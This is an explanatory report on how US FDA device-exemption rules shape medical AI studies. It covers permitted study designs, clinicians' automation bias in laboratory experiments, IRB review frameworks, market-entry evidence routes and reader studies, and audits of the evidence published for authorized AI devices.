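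Some of Smith's factors suggest a higher risk, because lung cancer is life-threatening, the input is an image and the software's logic is probably opaque. But the user is a specialist, there are usually days to decide, and the output is a mark for the radiologist to consider. If the radiologist reads every scan in full and no patient is sent for a biopsy because of a mark alone, an IRB could reasonably find a nonsignificant risk. The board should still ask how many extra scans and biopsies the false marks might cause. It should be more reluctant to waive consent here, because those procedures may exceed minimal risk and the patients are available to ask.

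**Replacing a reader.** The software sorts the scans, and no radiologist looks at those it marks as normal. Nobody in the study would catch a cancer it missed. This use meets the third criterion for significant risk because it is of substantial importance in diagnosis and an error could kill a patient. The hospital would need an approved IDE. It would also be testing a different kind of product, because the FDA classifies software that reduces or eliminates part of a clinician's work as computer triage, separately from detection.

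A study's details can still change its category. At a hospital where two radiologists read every scan, replacing one of them with software leaves a human reader, so a review board might decide that the study poses a nonsignificant risk. If a radiologist reads every scan before the hospital releases any result, the software has not really replaced anyone.

If the FDA had already cleared the detector as an aid for radiologists reading chest CT scans, the hospital could show its marks to radiologists in an exempt study, because that use matches the labeling. The hospital would not have to show that another method confirms the detector's results. A study that used the detector in place of a radiologist would still need the FDA's approval, because the clearance would not cover that use.

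## What can each permitted study design show, and what does it leave out?

Part 812 makes some research questions much easier to study than others. A test on archived scans needs only an IRB's approval, whereas a study of whether patients do better when radiologists act on the software's output can also require a risk determination, patients' consent and an IDE application. A team with little time or money will therefore tend to choose the test on archived scans.

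The mix of registered studies is consistent with this. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to find and classify 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that also lists studies from other countries. About 38% tested software on existing data and another 21% ran it in shadow mode, so well over half could not have measured an effect on anyone's care. The categories are approximate because language models assigned them from registry entries. Studies on existing data are also quicker and cheaper under any rules, so these figures do not prove that Part 812 caused the pattern.

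The designs in the table run from the furthest from patient care to the closest.

| Design | Usual position under Part 812 | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on old data | Exempt | Accuracy on cases with known answers | Performance on live data; any effect on clinicians |
| Shadow mode | Exempt | Accuracy and reliability on incoming patients | Over-reliance, changes in treatment, health outcomes |
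| Simulated cases or actors | Usually exempt or outside Part 812 | How people respond to the output, including wrong output | Behavior when a real patient is at stake |
| User preference | Exempt if it doesn't test safety or effectiveness and puts nobody at risk | Which display or report users like | Whether the preferred version is more accurate |
| Cleared device used as labeled | Exempt | Behavior and results in routine care | Other patients, settings and roles |
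| Trial in which the output affects treatment | Nonsignificant or significant risk | Effects on decisions and patients | Effects of the output alone, if a clinician must confirm it |

### Old data and shadow mode

A test on old data can be large, fast and easy to repeat, but it may still fail to predict live performance. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) explain why in *STEP*, a description of software for running shadow-mode studies in pathology. A hospital's current patients may differ from those in the archive, and its live data feed may differ from the research copy. Some variables in a finished record also don't exist yet when the software has to give its answer.

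Case mix is a further problem because researchers often add diseased cases to a test set to have enough to measure sensitivity. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that predictive values from such a set may not apply to routine practice. Suppose that software catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. Its alarms are right 90% of the time in a test set where half the patients have cancer, but only about 8% of the time in a population where 1% do.

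Shadow mode, which many researchers call a silent trial, deals with much of this because the software runs on incoming patients. It can also reveal failures unrelated to accuracy, such as overlooked eligible patients, missing slide images, crashed computing jobs, and results that arrive too late to matter. Campanella and colleagues ran their platform at three institutions with a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation from ordinary tissue slides. They cite a review that found only 75 silent evaluations of medical AI, in 16 countries.

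A review led by Adelaide University researchers found that some silent trials used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). No formal guidelines for such trials exist yet.

Even a well-run silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would rely too much on the software, because they do not see its output. Yousef and colleagues add that such a trial cannot directly establish savings in workload, changes in decisions or better outcomes for patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a shadow-mode study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), counts the absence of this automation bias as a safety advantage. This does make the trial safer, but the hospital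 learns nothing about the bias until clinicians can see the output.

Most silent trials judge the software against the ordinary diagnosis, so if it marks a real nodule that the radiologist missed, and nobody follows it up, the result is counted as a false alarm. Studies under the diagnostic exemption have a similar gap, because the exemption requires an established method to confirm the software's diagnosis. These studies can measure how often the software agrees with that method, but not what would have happened to patients if doctors had acted on the software alone. This matters most for software claimed to give better or earlier diagnoses than the established method. Researchers can partly fix the problem by checking a year or two later which patients turned out to have the disease.

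One variant lets clinicians see the output only after they have decided. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), a study at Singapore General Hospital, five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery before putting their questions to the chatbot. They recorded whether its advice matched that of the senior doctor they had consulted. This design measures agreement in real cases, with real users typing the questions, but it does not let the chatbot influence care.

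Withholding warnings that could help a patient also complicates informed consent, as *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) points out.

### Simulated cases and user preferences

Simulation lets researchers show people the output, including wrong output, without endangering a patient. Its weakness is that it differs from ordinary use. *What's the Difference?* (Mentzou et al., 2026) notes that AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, performed strongly in simulated consultations, but that these results do not represent how laypeople use a symptom checker every day. An actor follows a script that contains the relevant symptoms, whereas a worried person at home may leave them out.

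Simulated cases can also omit the task that matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested how AI advice affects decisions in breast imaging, but its participants worked from written descriptions instead of mammograms. The experiment could isolate the effect of the advice but could not show how the advice interacts with reading an image.

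Preference studies are even further from measuring benefit. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), radiologists chose between original ultrasound reports and AI-generated ones, first with the AI reports unedited and then after a radiologist had revised them. Reviews took 0.85 minutes longer on average in the second comparison. The study also measured agreement among the raters, but raters can agree on a fluent report that is wrong.

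A study of preference can easily become a study of effectiveness. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) had two experienced radiologists read ten CT cases, first alone and then with a model's reasoning and draft report. They rated the output's quality and usefulness, the time it saved and its influence on their clinical judgment. Asking about influence on judgment is close to asking about effectiveness, which the exemption for preference testing does not cover. With archived scans, the diagnostic exemption would probably apply instead. Ten cases are too few to show whether the influence was good.

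### Output that reaches patients

A US team can study live care without an IDE only when it uses a cleared device within its label. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced FDA-authorized software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

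A laboratory experiment could hardly have observed a change that took two years. But the radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it. Follow-up scans help only a little. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. That could mean that the first diagnosis was wrong or that treatment had worked.

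A comparison group makes such a study stronger. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, a hospital made a commercial fracture detector available every other day, and doctors could ignore it. Faults in the hospital's own systems made the detector unavailable on about 16 study days, which is useful information about deployment. A US hospital could use the same schedule without an IDE if the product's label covered the patients and the detector's role. Because of this requirement, evidence from live care accumulates mainly on uses that makers chose to submit to the FDA.

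Only a trial in which the output affects treatment can show whether an unauthorized device, or a new use of an authorized one, improves care. Many of the registered studies are too small for that. Rokach found a median enrollment of 193, and 35% of studies planned or enrolled fewer than 100 people. If none of 193 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which would be high for software that reads millions of scans.

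In most trials of this kind, a clinician also reviews the software's output before it affects the patient's care, so the trials measure the combined performance of clinician and software, not the software alone. Rokach counted only 184 trials of systems that adjust treatment with little or no human review, and 125 of them concerned automatic control of blood glucose. A rare trial outside that field randomizes patients undergoing surgical abortion to sedation controlled by either an algorithm or an anesthesiologist.

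### Altering a cleared device

Hospital researchers often want to study a cleared product in ways that depart from its label. They may want to lower its alarm threshold, add a display that explains its findings, or try it on children when the FDA cleared it only for adults. The labeled-use exemption does not cover these studies.

In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, the physicians Awais and Rehman (2026) distinguish three kinds of local work in hospitals. They expect every hospital to check a product's accuracy on its own patients. They think a hospital may change the threshold if the product's specifications and the hospital's governance allow it, but that retraining or modifying the model will almost always need the vendor's involvement and regulatory review.

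The consequences for a research team depend on what it changes. Adjusting a threshold that the maker lets users set may fall within the label, in which case the study's status stays the same. If the team has to override the maker's settings, it is studying an unauthorized version. Testing the software in children adds a new patient group, even though the code is the same. Changes to the display are the most awkward case because they can affect the radiologist's response, which is what the researchers want to measure. For example, a heatmap showing which part of a scan drove the software's finding leaves the prediction the same but changes what the radiologist sees.

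The team can still test a new threshold or a new patient group on old scans or in shadow mode. Neither method can measure the heatmap's effect, which occurs only when someone looks at it. For that, the team would need either a live study with a risk determination or a laboratory study. An IRB might well find that the live study poses nonsignificant risk, but the team would still have to meet the abbreviated IDE requirements and would often need each patient's consent.

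The FDA's rules are only part of the reason this research stays in the laboratory. A team usually cannot alter a proprietary product without the vendor's help. To measure over-reliance efficiently, researchers also have to show clinicians wrong answers on purpose, which no IRB should allow in real care. If they instead wait for natural errors from software that is wrong 5% of the time, they will see about one error in every 20 cases.

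Laboratory teams therefore often work with software that no hospital uses. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), a chest X-ray experiment, lists among its limitations that its model was academic and had no FDA or European certification, that the setting did not fully resemble clinical practice, and that the readers were residents and medical students.

### What the laboratory studies found

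In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a software display that withholds predictions likely to be wrong and shows a message leaving the decision to the clinician. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. They built the cases from 45 real patients whose diagnoses several physicians had established from the records. The study was exempt from IRB review.

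Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six contained at least one prediction that the mechanism had marked as potentially harmful. The researchers randomized 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the version that withheld some. On the affected decisions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who learned that the software had abstained left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

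The experiment shows that clinicians whose software abstains can behave differently from clinicians with no software. Developers often assume the two behave alike when they estimate the value of abstention by combining old AI predictions with old human decisions, so those estimates may be wrong. However, the experiment's abstention mechanism caught every error because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and a real mechanism would miss some. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

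In the web experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI estimates. They judged half the patches under time pressure. The AI improved accuracy on average, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The paper describes the study as an initial investigation of one specialty and one task, with a small sample and no source of stress other than time pressure.

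Explanations do not reliably protect people from bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray images before and after they saw a heatmap and the software's yes-or-no decision. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

It is less clear how much experience protects readers from AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false marks on brain scans strongly swayed inexperienced readers but had no effect on how often very experienced ones rated a scan as unremarkable. That study had only nine readers and 20 cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a larger mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which even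 very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI gave the wrong category.

The experimenters in these studies chose how often the AI would fail. In the mammogram experiment, it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, after ten correct ones to build trust. The results measure how clinicians respond to an error, not how much harm a product does. If the 12-point loss in the respiratory study applied to a product that was wrong on one decision in ten, it would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 points, and gains on the other nine decisions might outweigh that loss. The experiments can also understate harm, because participants have no backlog and have not become complacent after months of correct output.

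### The three-stage review framework

IRBs must review all these designs, often with little expertise in AI. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that boards match their scrutiny to how close a project is to affecting people. Before each stage begins, the research team would state what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions it must not be used for.

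1. Discovery: the team trains a model, usually on old data. The IRB concentrates on the quality of the data, consent and scientific design, and the researchers may not claim that the tool is useful in practice.
2. Validation: people may review, rate or interpret the outputs, but the outputs may not influence real decisions. The approval letter should list the controls. A human always confirms the output, and nobody enters it in the patient's record. In clinical studies, the IRB formally determines at this stage whether the software is a medical device.
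3. Deployment as research: the outputs influence decisions. The IRB checks that people can override them without penalty, that participants know AI is involved, that someone monitors performance against preset limits, and that a plan exists for switching the system off.

The stages guide reviewers but do not replace the FDA's categories. For example, a study of a cleared device used within its label belongs in the third stage because it affects care, but it is exempt from most of Part 812. The boundary of the second stage is also unclear. Eto and colleagues describe clinical testing in that stage as separate from live patient data, but they also allow testing alongside standard care, which seems to include shadow mode. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) presents shadow mode as work that needs a formal device determination.

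The second stage leaves the same gap as the diagnostic exemption. It tests whether the AI behaves as intended when people interact with it, but clinicians cannot act on the output, which is the interaction that matters most. A team may therefore meet every requirement of that stage and enter the third with no evidence on over-reliance in real care. The laboratory studies could fill some of that gap if IRBs asked for them.

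Eto and co-authors presented the framework at more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, where reviewers worked through fictitious studies, and they report that 21 or more institutions have adopted or adapted it. *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a toolkit from the company WCG and the MRCT Center, a research center at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, uses the same three stages and directs reviewers at the second to consider whether a study would need an IDE. Eto and a co-author, Mark Lifson, sat on the task force that wrote the toolkit, so it is not an independent endorsement of the earlier framework.

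The evidence that the framework works is feedback from reviewers, who reported greater confidence and thanked the presenters. Eto and colleagues criticize an earlier pilot at the Department of Veterans Affairs because it recorded reviewers' attitudes but did not show that participants were better protected. The same criticism applies to their own evidence, because they do not compare IRB decisions, review times or harms to participants before and after adoption.

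Such a comparison is feasible. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined public consent documents from 114 AI trials and found that 58% did not disclose the type of AI or its use, and 18% mentioned no risks. The versions participants signed may have differed. Researchers could check whether consent forms improved at institutions that adopted the framework.

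Following the framework may also require IRBs to do more than the law allows. Eto and colleagues stress that AI shifts risk from research subjects to the larger population the finished system will affect. But Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that, under the Common Rule, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. IRBs differ in how they interpret that exclusion.

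### Do the rules stop studies from happening?

There is little direct evidence on how often FDA rules block or delay an AI study. *From promise to practice* (2025), a review of AI in abdominal radiology, calls the lack of FDA clearance or its equivalent a primary deterrent to clinical deployment. It does not count the tools affected, and the claim concerns use in hospitals, not research.

The evidence for other barriers is stronger. *AI as an intervention* (2025) notes that randomized trials of AI are expensive, and Campanella and colleagues describe the custom engineering that even a silent trial requires. Longo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of AI studies in the NHS lead to routine use, and attribute this to engineering, organizational, regulatory and cultural obstacles. The FDA does not regulate the NHS, so much of the difficulty would probably remain if Part 812 were more lenient,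 although Britain has its own device rules.

Rokach found that observational studies began to outnumber interventional ones in 2020, but that by 2025 interventional studies were ahead again, 648 to 583. The proposed causes of these shifts are the pandemic and the spread of AI tools inside electronic record systems. Part 812's main categories did not change in those years, so they cannot explain the shifts.

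The regional distribution of studies is weak evidence about the effect of FDA regulation. Western Europe accounts for 33% of the registered studies, North America for 27% and East Asia, mostly China, for 21%. These shares are not adjusted for population or research spending, and every region has its own rules. The registry is American, so it may miss foreign studies that researchers registered only in their own countries.

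Individual studies from abroad show that some hospitals face lighter approval requirements. The Singapore hospital's research office classed the chatbot study as quality assessment and required no ethics approval. In the NHS chest X-ray study, local governance teams could approve shadow mode as a service evaluation. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a hospital that built its own software to detect diabetic eye disease and compared general practitioners' screening decisions before and after introducing it. A similar study in the US would probably have needed a risk determination, but it might then have gone ahead without an application to the FDA.

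Answering the question would require data on studies that never started, and no registry lists them. The FDA would know mainly about those whose sponsors had applied for an IDE. IRB files probably hold the best records. They would show how many investigators withdrew a protocol, or redesigned it as a test on old data, after the board asked for a risk determination.

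## What evidence do AI devices have when they reach the market?

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market with evidence that they are accurate on archived cases or similar to an older product, but without a study of whether patients do better. For most products, the FDA accepts tests on archived data, which Part 812 makes easy to run. The evidence a company must provide depends on its route to market and on how much of a clinician's work the software takes over.

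### What each route asks a company to show

In a 510(k) submission, a company compares its product with an older device, called the predicate. If the two have the same intended use and technology, the company may need little further comparison. If the technology differs, the company must show that this doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

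An AI-enabled device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI if it passes the same legal test, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what companies should submit. For example, a company whose neural network measures the heart's chambers on ultrasound might cite an older program in which a technician traces them by hand.

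Once the FDA clears a device, later products can use it as their predicate. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) argues that gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next this way. The FDA can ask for performance data on every new device, so a company cannot simply rely on its predicate's accuracy data. But the standard of evidence carries over, so if the first product only had to be shown to help radiologists find more nodules, no successor has to show that patients live longer.

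When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets requirements for the new device type, known as special controls. These often specify the tests that later products must pass, so one De Novo decision can set the evidence standard for all 510(k) products of that type.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, identified the regulatory route of each of the 903 devices on the FDA's AI list at the end of August 2024. Two more were exempt from 510(k) review.

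| Route | What the company must show | Usual evidence for AI software | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is as safe and effective as its predicate | Standalone test, often with a reader study if the software advises a clinician | 877 |
| De Novo | General and special controls are enough to assure safety and effectiveness | Clinical study on archived or new patients | 22 |
| PMA | The device itself is safe and effective | Clinical investigation | 2 |

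### Standalone test, reader study or prospective study

A standalone test measures the software's accuracy on cases with known answers, with no clinician involved. In a reader study, clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without the software. A prospective study enrolls patients first and collects their data afterward, according to a protocol.

In the draft guidance, the FDA expects the type of study to depend on how independently a device acts, from tools that assist a clinician to systems that act more on their own. A standalone test is usually enough if someone can check the output directly against a known answer and the software does not advise on a diagnosis. Typical examples are programs that outline an organ or measure its volume. Many triage programs, which move urgent scans up the queue, also qualify because a radiologist still reads every scan in full.

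The FDA usually expects a reader study for imaging software that helps a clinician reach a decision, because such software is useful only if the clinician does better with it. The software's accuracy alone cannot show that. A detection program with high standalone accuracy might still distract radiologists with false marks, or catch only the cancers they would have found anyway. Some companies need to run both a reader study and a standalone accuracy test.

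The FDA has no general rule on when a study must be prospective. A prospective study matters most when stored data cannot reproduce how people will use the product. For example, trained staff took the pictures in a specialist clinic's archive, so the archive cannot show what happens when a nurse takes them for the first time. A prospective study also matters more when no clinician checks the result.

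The FDA suggests other tests for some products. For software that estimates a quantity, it suggests repeated measurements on the same patient, and for monitors that need recalibration, checking that readings stay stable over time. For software that predicts disease, it suggests following patients over time and comparing predicted with actual risk.

Innolitics' *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022), a commentary by a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, notes that in practice the agency's demands for clinical studies of radiology detection software still varied significantly in early 2024.

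### The January 2025 draft guidance

The FDA published its draft guidance on January 7, 2025, and invited comments. Two major trade associations objected that it was at least partly redundant with existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*). The agency put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, which covered documents it would finish if resources allowed, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported. On October 1, 2026, it moved the document to its top-priority list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

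Like the FDA's other guidance, the document would not be binding on companies even once finalized. But it describes what FDA reviewers have learned to look for in AI products, and several of its recommendations address ways a test can overstate the software's performance.

The FDA recommends that companies collect test data from different sites than the development data and keep it away from the developers. Otherwise a model may score well by recognizing quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients. The agency generally considers a single test site inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also warns that AI devices may need a higher proportion of US test data than other devices, because a model trained and tested abroad may behave differently on American patients.

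Companies should also set their goals and plan their analysis before they see the results, and account for statistical uncertainty. Suppose the goal is to detect at least 85% of cancers, and the software finds 90 of the 100 in the test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so the software fails because the lower end is below 85%. If it found 360 of 400 cancers, also 90%, the interval would be about 87% to 93%, and it would pass. Companies therefore have a reason to collect enough cases.

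The FDA wants separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, because a device can perform well overall but poorly in one group. However, a company needs enough patients in a group for a statistical test only if it makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise, it can report results for older patients, for example, from a sample too small to reveal any but a very large difference in performance.

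When software rejects poor images before analyzing them, the FDA recommends reporting how many cases it rejected and including a worst-case analysis that counts those cases as errors. Suppose two skin-cancer apps use the same model, which detects 85 of 100 cancers. The first app rejects photographs of 15 of the cancers as too blurry, including 12 that the model would have missed. It then detects 82 of the remaining 85, or 96%, while the second app, which accepts every photograph, detects 85%. If the rejected photographs count as missed cancers, the first app's figure falls to 82%.

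### How a reader study works

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the FDA's final guidance on clinical testing of software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. Reader studies have been a standard method in radiology for decades.

**Choosing the cases.** Researchers collect archived scans for which the correct diagnosis is known. For example, a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a clear scan a year or two later can confirm that a patient was healthy. If no such evidence exists, a panel of experts may decide the diagnosis, and the FDA asks companies to report how often such experts disagree. Screening mammography finds roughly five cancers per 1,000 women, so a random set of 300 mammograms would contain only one or two. Researchers therefore add scans that show cancer, as they do in other tests on archived data. Adding them does not by itself distort sensitivity, which is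 measured only on patients with the disease, or specificity, measured only on patients without it. But radiologists who expect many cancers may look harder than they would in routine practice.

The readers in a study should resemble the people who will use the product. If a company plans to sell to community hospitals, a study with only breast specialists from academic centers could understate or overstate the software's benefit, because experts may gain less from it but may also be better at ignoring its mistakes.

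In a crossover design, each reader reads the same cases twice, once with the software and once without it. Half the readers start with the software and half start without it, which spreads the effects of practice and fatigue over both conditions. A washout period, commonly four weeks or more, separates the two readings to let readers forget the cases. Otherwise, someone who had seen the software mark a tumor might remember it when reading the case unaided.

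Some studies use a cheaper sequential design, in which the reader judges a case alone and then immediately again with the software's output. This resembles how clinicians use products that they consult only after their own reading. But readers may take less care with the first reading because they know help is coming.

Each reader scores how suspicious each case looks. The researchers then compare each reader's scores with the known answers, usually with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This curve plots the share of diseased patients the reader would catch against the share of healthy patients the reader would wrongly flag, at every possible cutoff score. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 1 if the scores perfectly separate diseased from healthy patients and 0.5 if the reader is guessing.

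The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The following example has one reader and six patients.

| Patient | Cancer? | Score without software | Score with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80 | 80 |
| B | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| C | Yes | 30 | 45 |
| D | No | 50 | 50 |
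| E | No | 40 | 40 |
| F | No | 10 | 10 |

Three patients with cancer and three without make nine pairs. Without the software, the reader scores cancer patients A and B above all three healthy patients, but scores cancer patient C above only F. That makes seven of the nine pairs correct, an AUC of 0.78. With the software, the reader also scores C above E, so eight pairs are correct and the AUC is 0.89, a gain of 0.11.

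A real study averages this difference over many readers and hundreds of cases. The confidence interval has to account for how much the result could change with different readers and different cases, which requires a multi-reader multi-case analysis. To show that the software helps, the company needs the whole interval for the difference to lie above zero. If the company only needs to show that readers do no worse with the new product than with the predicate, the interval only has to exclude a loss larger than a limit fixed in advance.

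The example also shows that software can raise the AUC without changing any decisions. Suppose the reader calls back every patient who scores 50 or more. With or without the software, the reader calls back A, B and D, and C's cancer goes undetected. It therefore helps to check whether a study also reports sensitivity and specificity at the threshold clinicians use to make decisions.

### Two De Novo devices, two kinds of study

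The FDA has accepted very different studies even for new types of device. In May 2025 it granted a De Novo request for Clairity's Allix5, software that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. The main study was retrospective and covered 77,511 exams from 44,112 patients, according to Innolitics' *Allix5* (2025), which reproduces the FDA's order and summarizes the evidence. Clairity had trained the software on 485,746 exams from 22 clinical sites and tested it at five.

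The software's AUC was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.72, which met the goal of a lower bound of at least 0.64. This means that if we randomly choose one woman who develops cancer and one who doesn't, the software gives the first woman the higher risk about 70% of the time. An AUC of 0.70 would be poor for a program that finds existing tumors, but predicting a cancer that may not exist yet is harder.

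The study also tested calibration, or whether predicted risks match actual cancer rates. If the software estimates a 2% risk for each of 1,000 women, about 20 of them should develop cancer. A model can rank women correctly and still overstate everyone's risk, so a good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. Allix5 also met its calibration goal. The study did not demonstrate effectiveness in women with breast implants.

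A retrospective design suits this product because checking its predictions takes five years, and Clairity could use old mammograms from women whose later history it knew. The drawback is that no doctor or patient in the study acted on a score. The FDA's order, as Innolitics reproduces it, lists overreliance on the output among the risks to health. To control that risk, it relies on labeling and monitoring after sale, and doesn't require a study of how doctors use the score. The special controls will apply to later products of the same type, so their makers won't have to run such a study either, unless the FDA asks for more.

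The other device is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in April 2018. Primary care clinics use it to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness, and to determine whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor interprets the photographs.

The main study of IDx-DR prospectively enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after brief training. A separate reading center made the reference diagnosis from more detailed images, without seeing the software's results. Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company that developed the software, and colleagues reported in 2018 that it detected 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy, against a goal of 85%, and correctly cleared about 90% of the others, against a goal of 82.5%. The software produced a result for about 96%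 of participants.

An archive cannot provide evidence like that last figure. Photographs from an eye clinic would mostly be sharp, so a test on them would not show how often an inexperienced operator takes an unusable picture. The device's autonomous role also made a missed case more serious, since nobody at the clinic could be expected to catch it.

The retrospective study had many times more patients, but the prospective one was much closer to ordinary use. Neither measured whether patients were better off. The retinopathy study did not test whether people with a positive result saw a specialist or kept their sight, and the breast-cancer study did not test whether a high score led to earlier treatment.

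### What the audits found

Three recent audits tried to find out what evidence is publicly available for AI devices as a group.

Windecker and colleagues read the FDA's public documents for each of the 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%), a statement that none had been done for 218 (24%), and no mention of whether one had been done for 180 (20%). Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomized, and 12 were randomized. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Results by sex were available for 145 of the 505 studies, and results by age for 117.

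Only 53 of the 903 devices, about one in 17, had a study that was clearly prospective. Companies do not all use the term "clinical performance study" in the same way, and a summary may state that no clinical study was necessary but still describe a standalone test on archived scans. Some of the 218 devices may therefore have been tested on patient data before they reached the market.

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of the 1,357 AI devices authorized through December 5, 2025, together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also extracted trial numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages and looked for papers linked to those trials. They could connect only 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Trials of 28 of these devices had a primary endpoint of diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, trials of three measured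 the process of care, and trials of three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

| Specialty | Share with a registered trial | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Other specialties | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |

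Radiology's tiny share probably reflects the kind of evidence the FDA accepts there. Companies usually test imaging software with reader studies on archived scans, and they often don't have to register these studies.

The paper's title claims that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", which is too strong for this method. A 510(k) summary dates from the time of clearance, so it cannot cite a later trial. The PubMed search might find such a trial, but only if the paper names the device. The audit also counted a trial as patient-centered only if its primary endpoint was, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. The FDA's list counts authorizations, so a trial of one version of a product may leave its other versions looking untested. The data handling also has flaws, since four of the 34 supposedly prospective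 trials appear in the results as retrospective. Three is best read as a minimum, though even ten times that number would be about 2% of devices.

The third audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), examined whether 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 disclosed evidence on six principles from an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI. The team searched the summaries for keywords, then had seven researchers judge whether each mention amounted to real evidence.

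The analysis covered 519 summaries, after excluding 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Robustness, which includes repeated measurements and tests with different equipment, appeared in 58% of the 519, fairness across patient groups in 25%, and explanations of the output in 3.5%. No summary covered all six principles, and 128 turned out to have no evidence on any of them.

These percentages overstate disclosure because they leave out the 586 summaries that disclosed the least. Of all 1,105 summaries, 27% cover robustness and 12% cover fairness, while 65% contain no evidence on any principle. However, some of the criteria go beyond what the FDA asks for. An explanation of the output may have little value for a program that measures the volume of a ventricle.

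The share of analyzed summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 13% in 2021 to 34% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36% to 16%. The share that covered three or more principles did not change significantly.

### Missing or unpublished?

When an audit finds no public study of an AI device, there may be no study, the FDA may have one that was never published, or the audit may have missed a published one. If no study exists, someone has to pay for one. If the FDA has an unpublished study, the company or the agency could publish the results at little cost.

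The audits can separate these cases only in part.

| Gap in the public record | Devices | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents state that there was no clinical study | 218 of 903 | Missing, though a test on stored data may exist |
| Documents do not mention a clinical study | 180 of 903 | Unknown |
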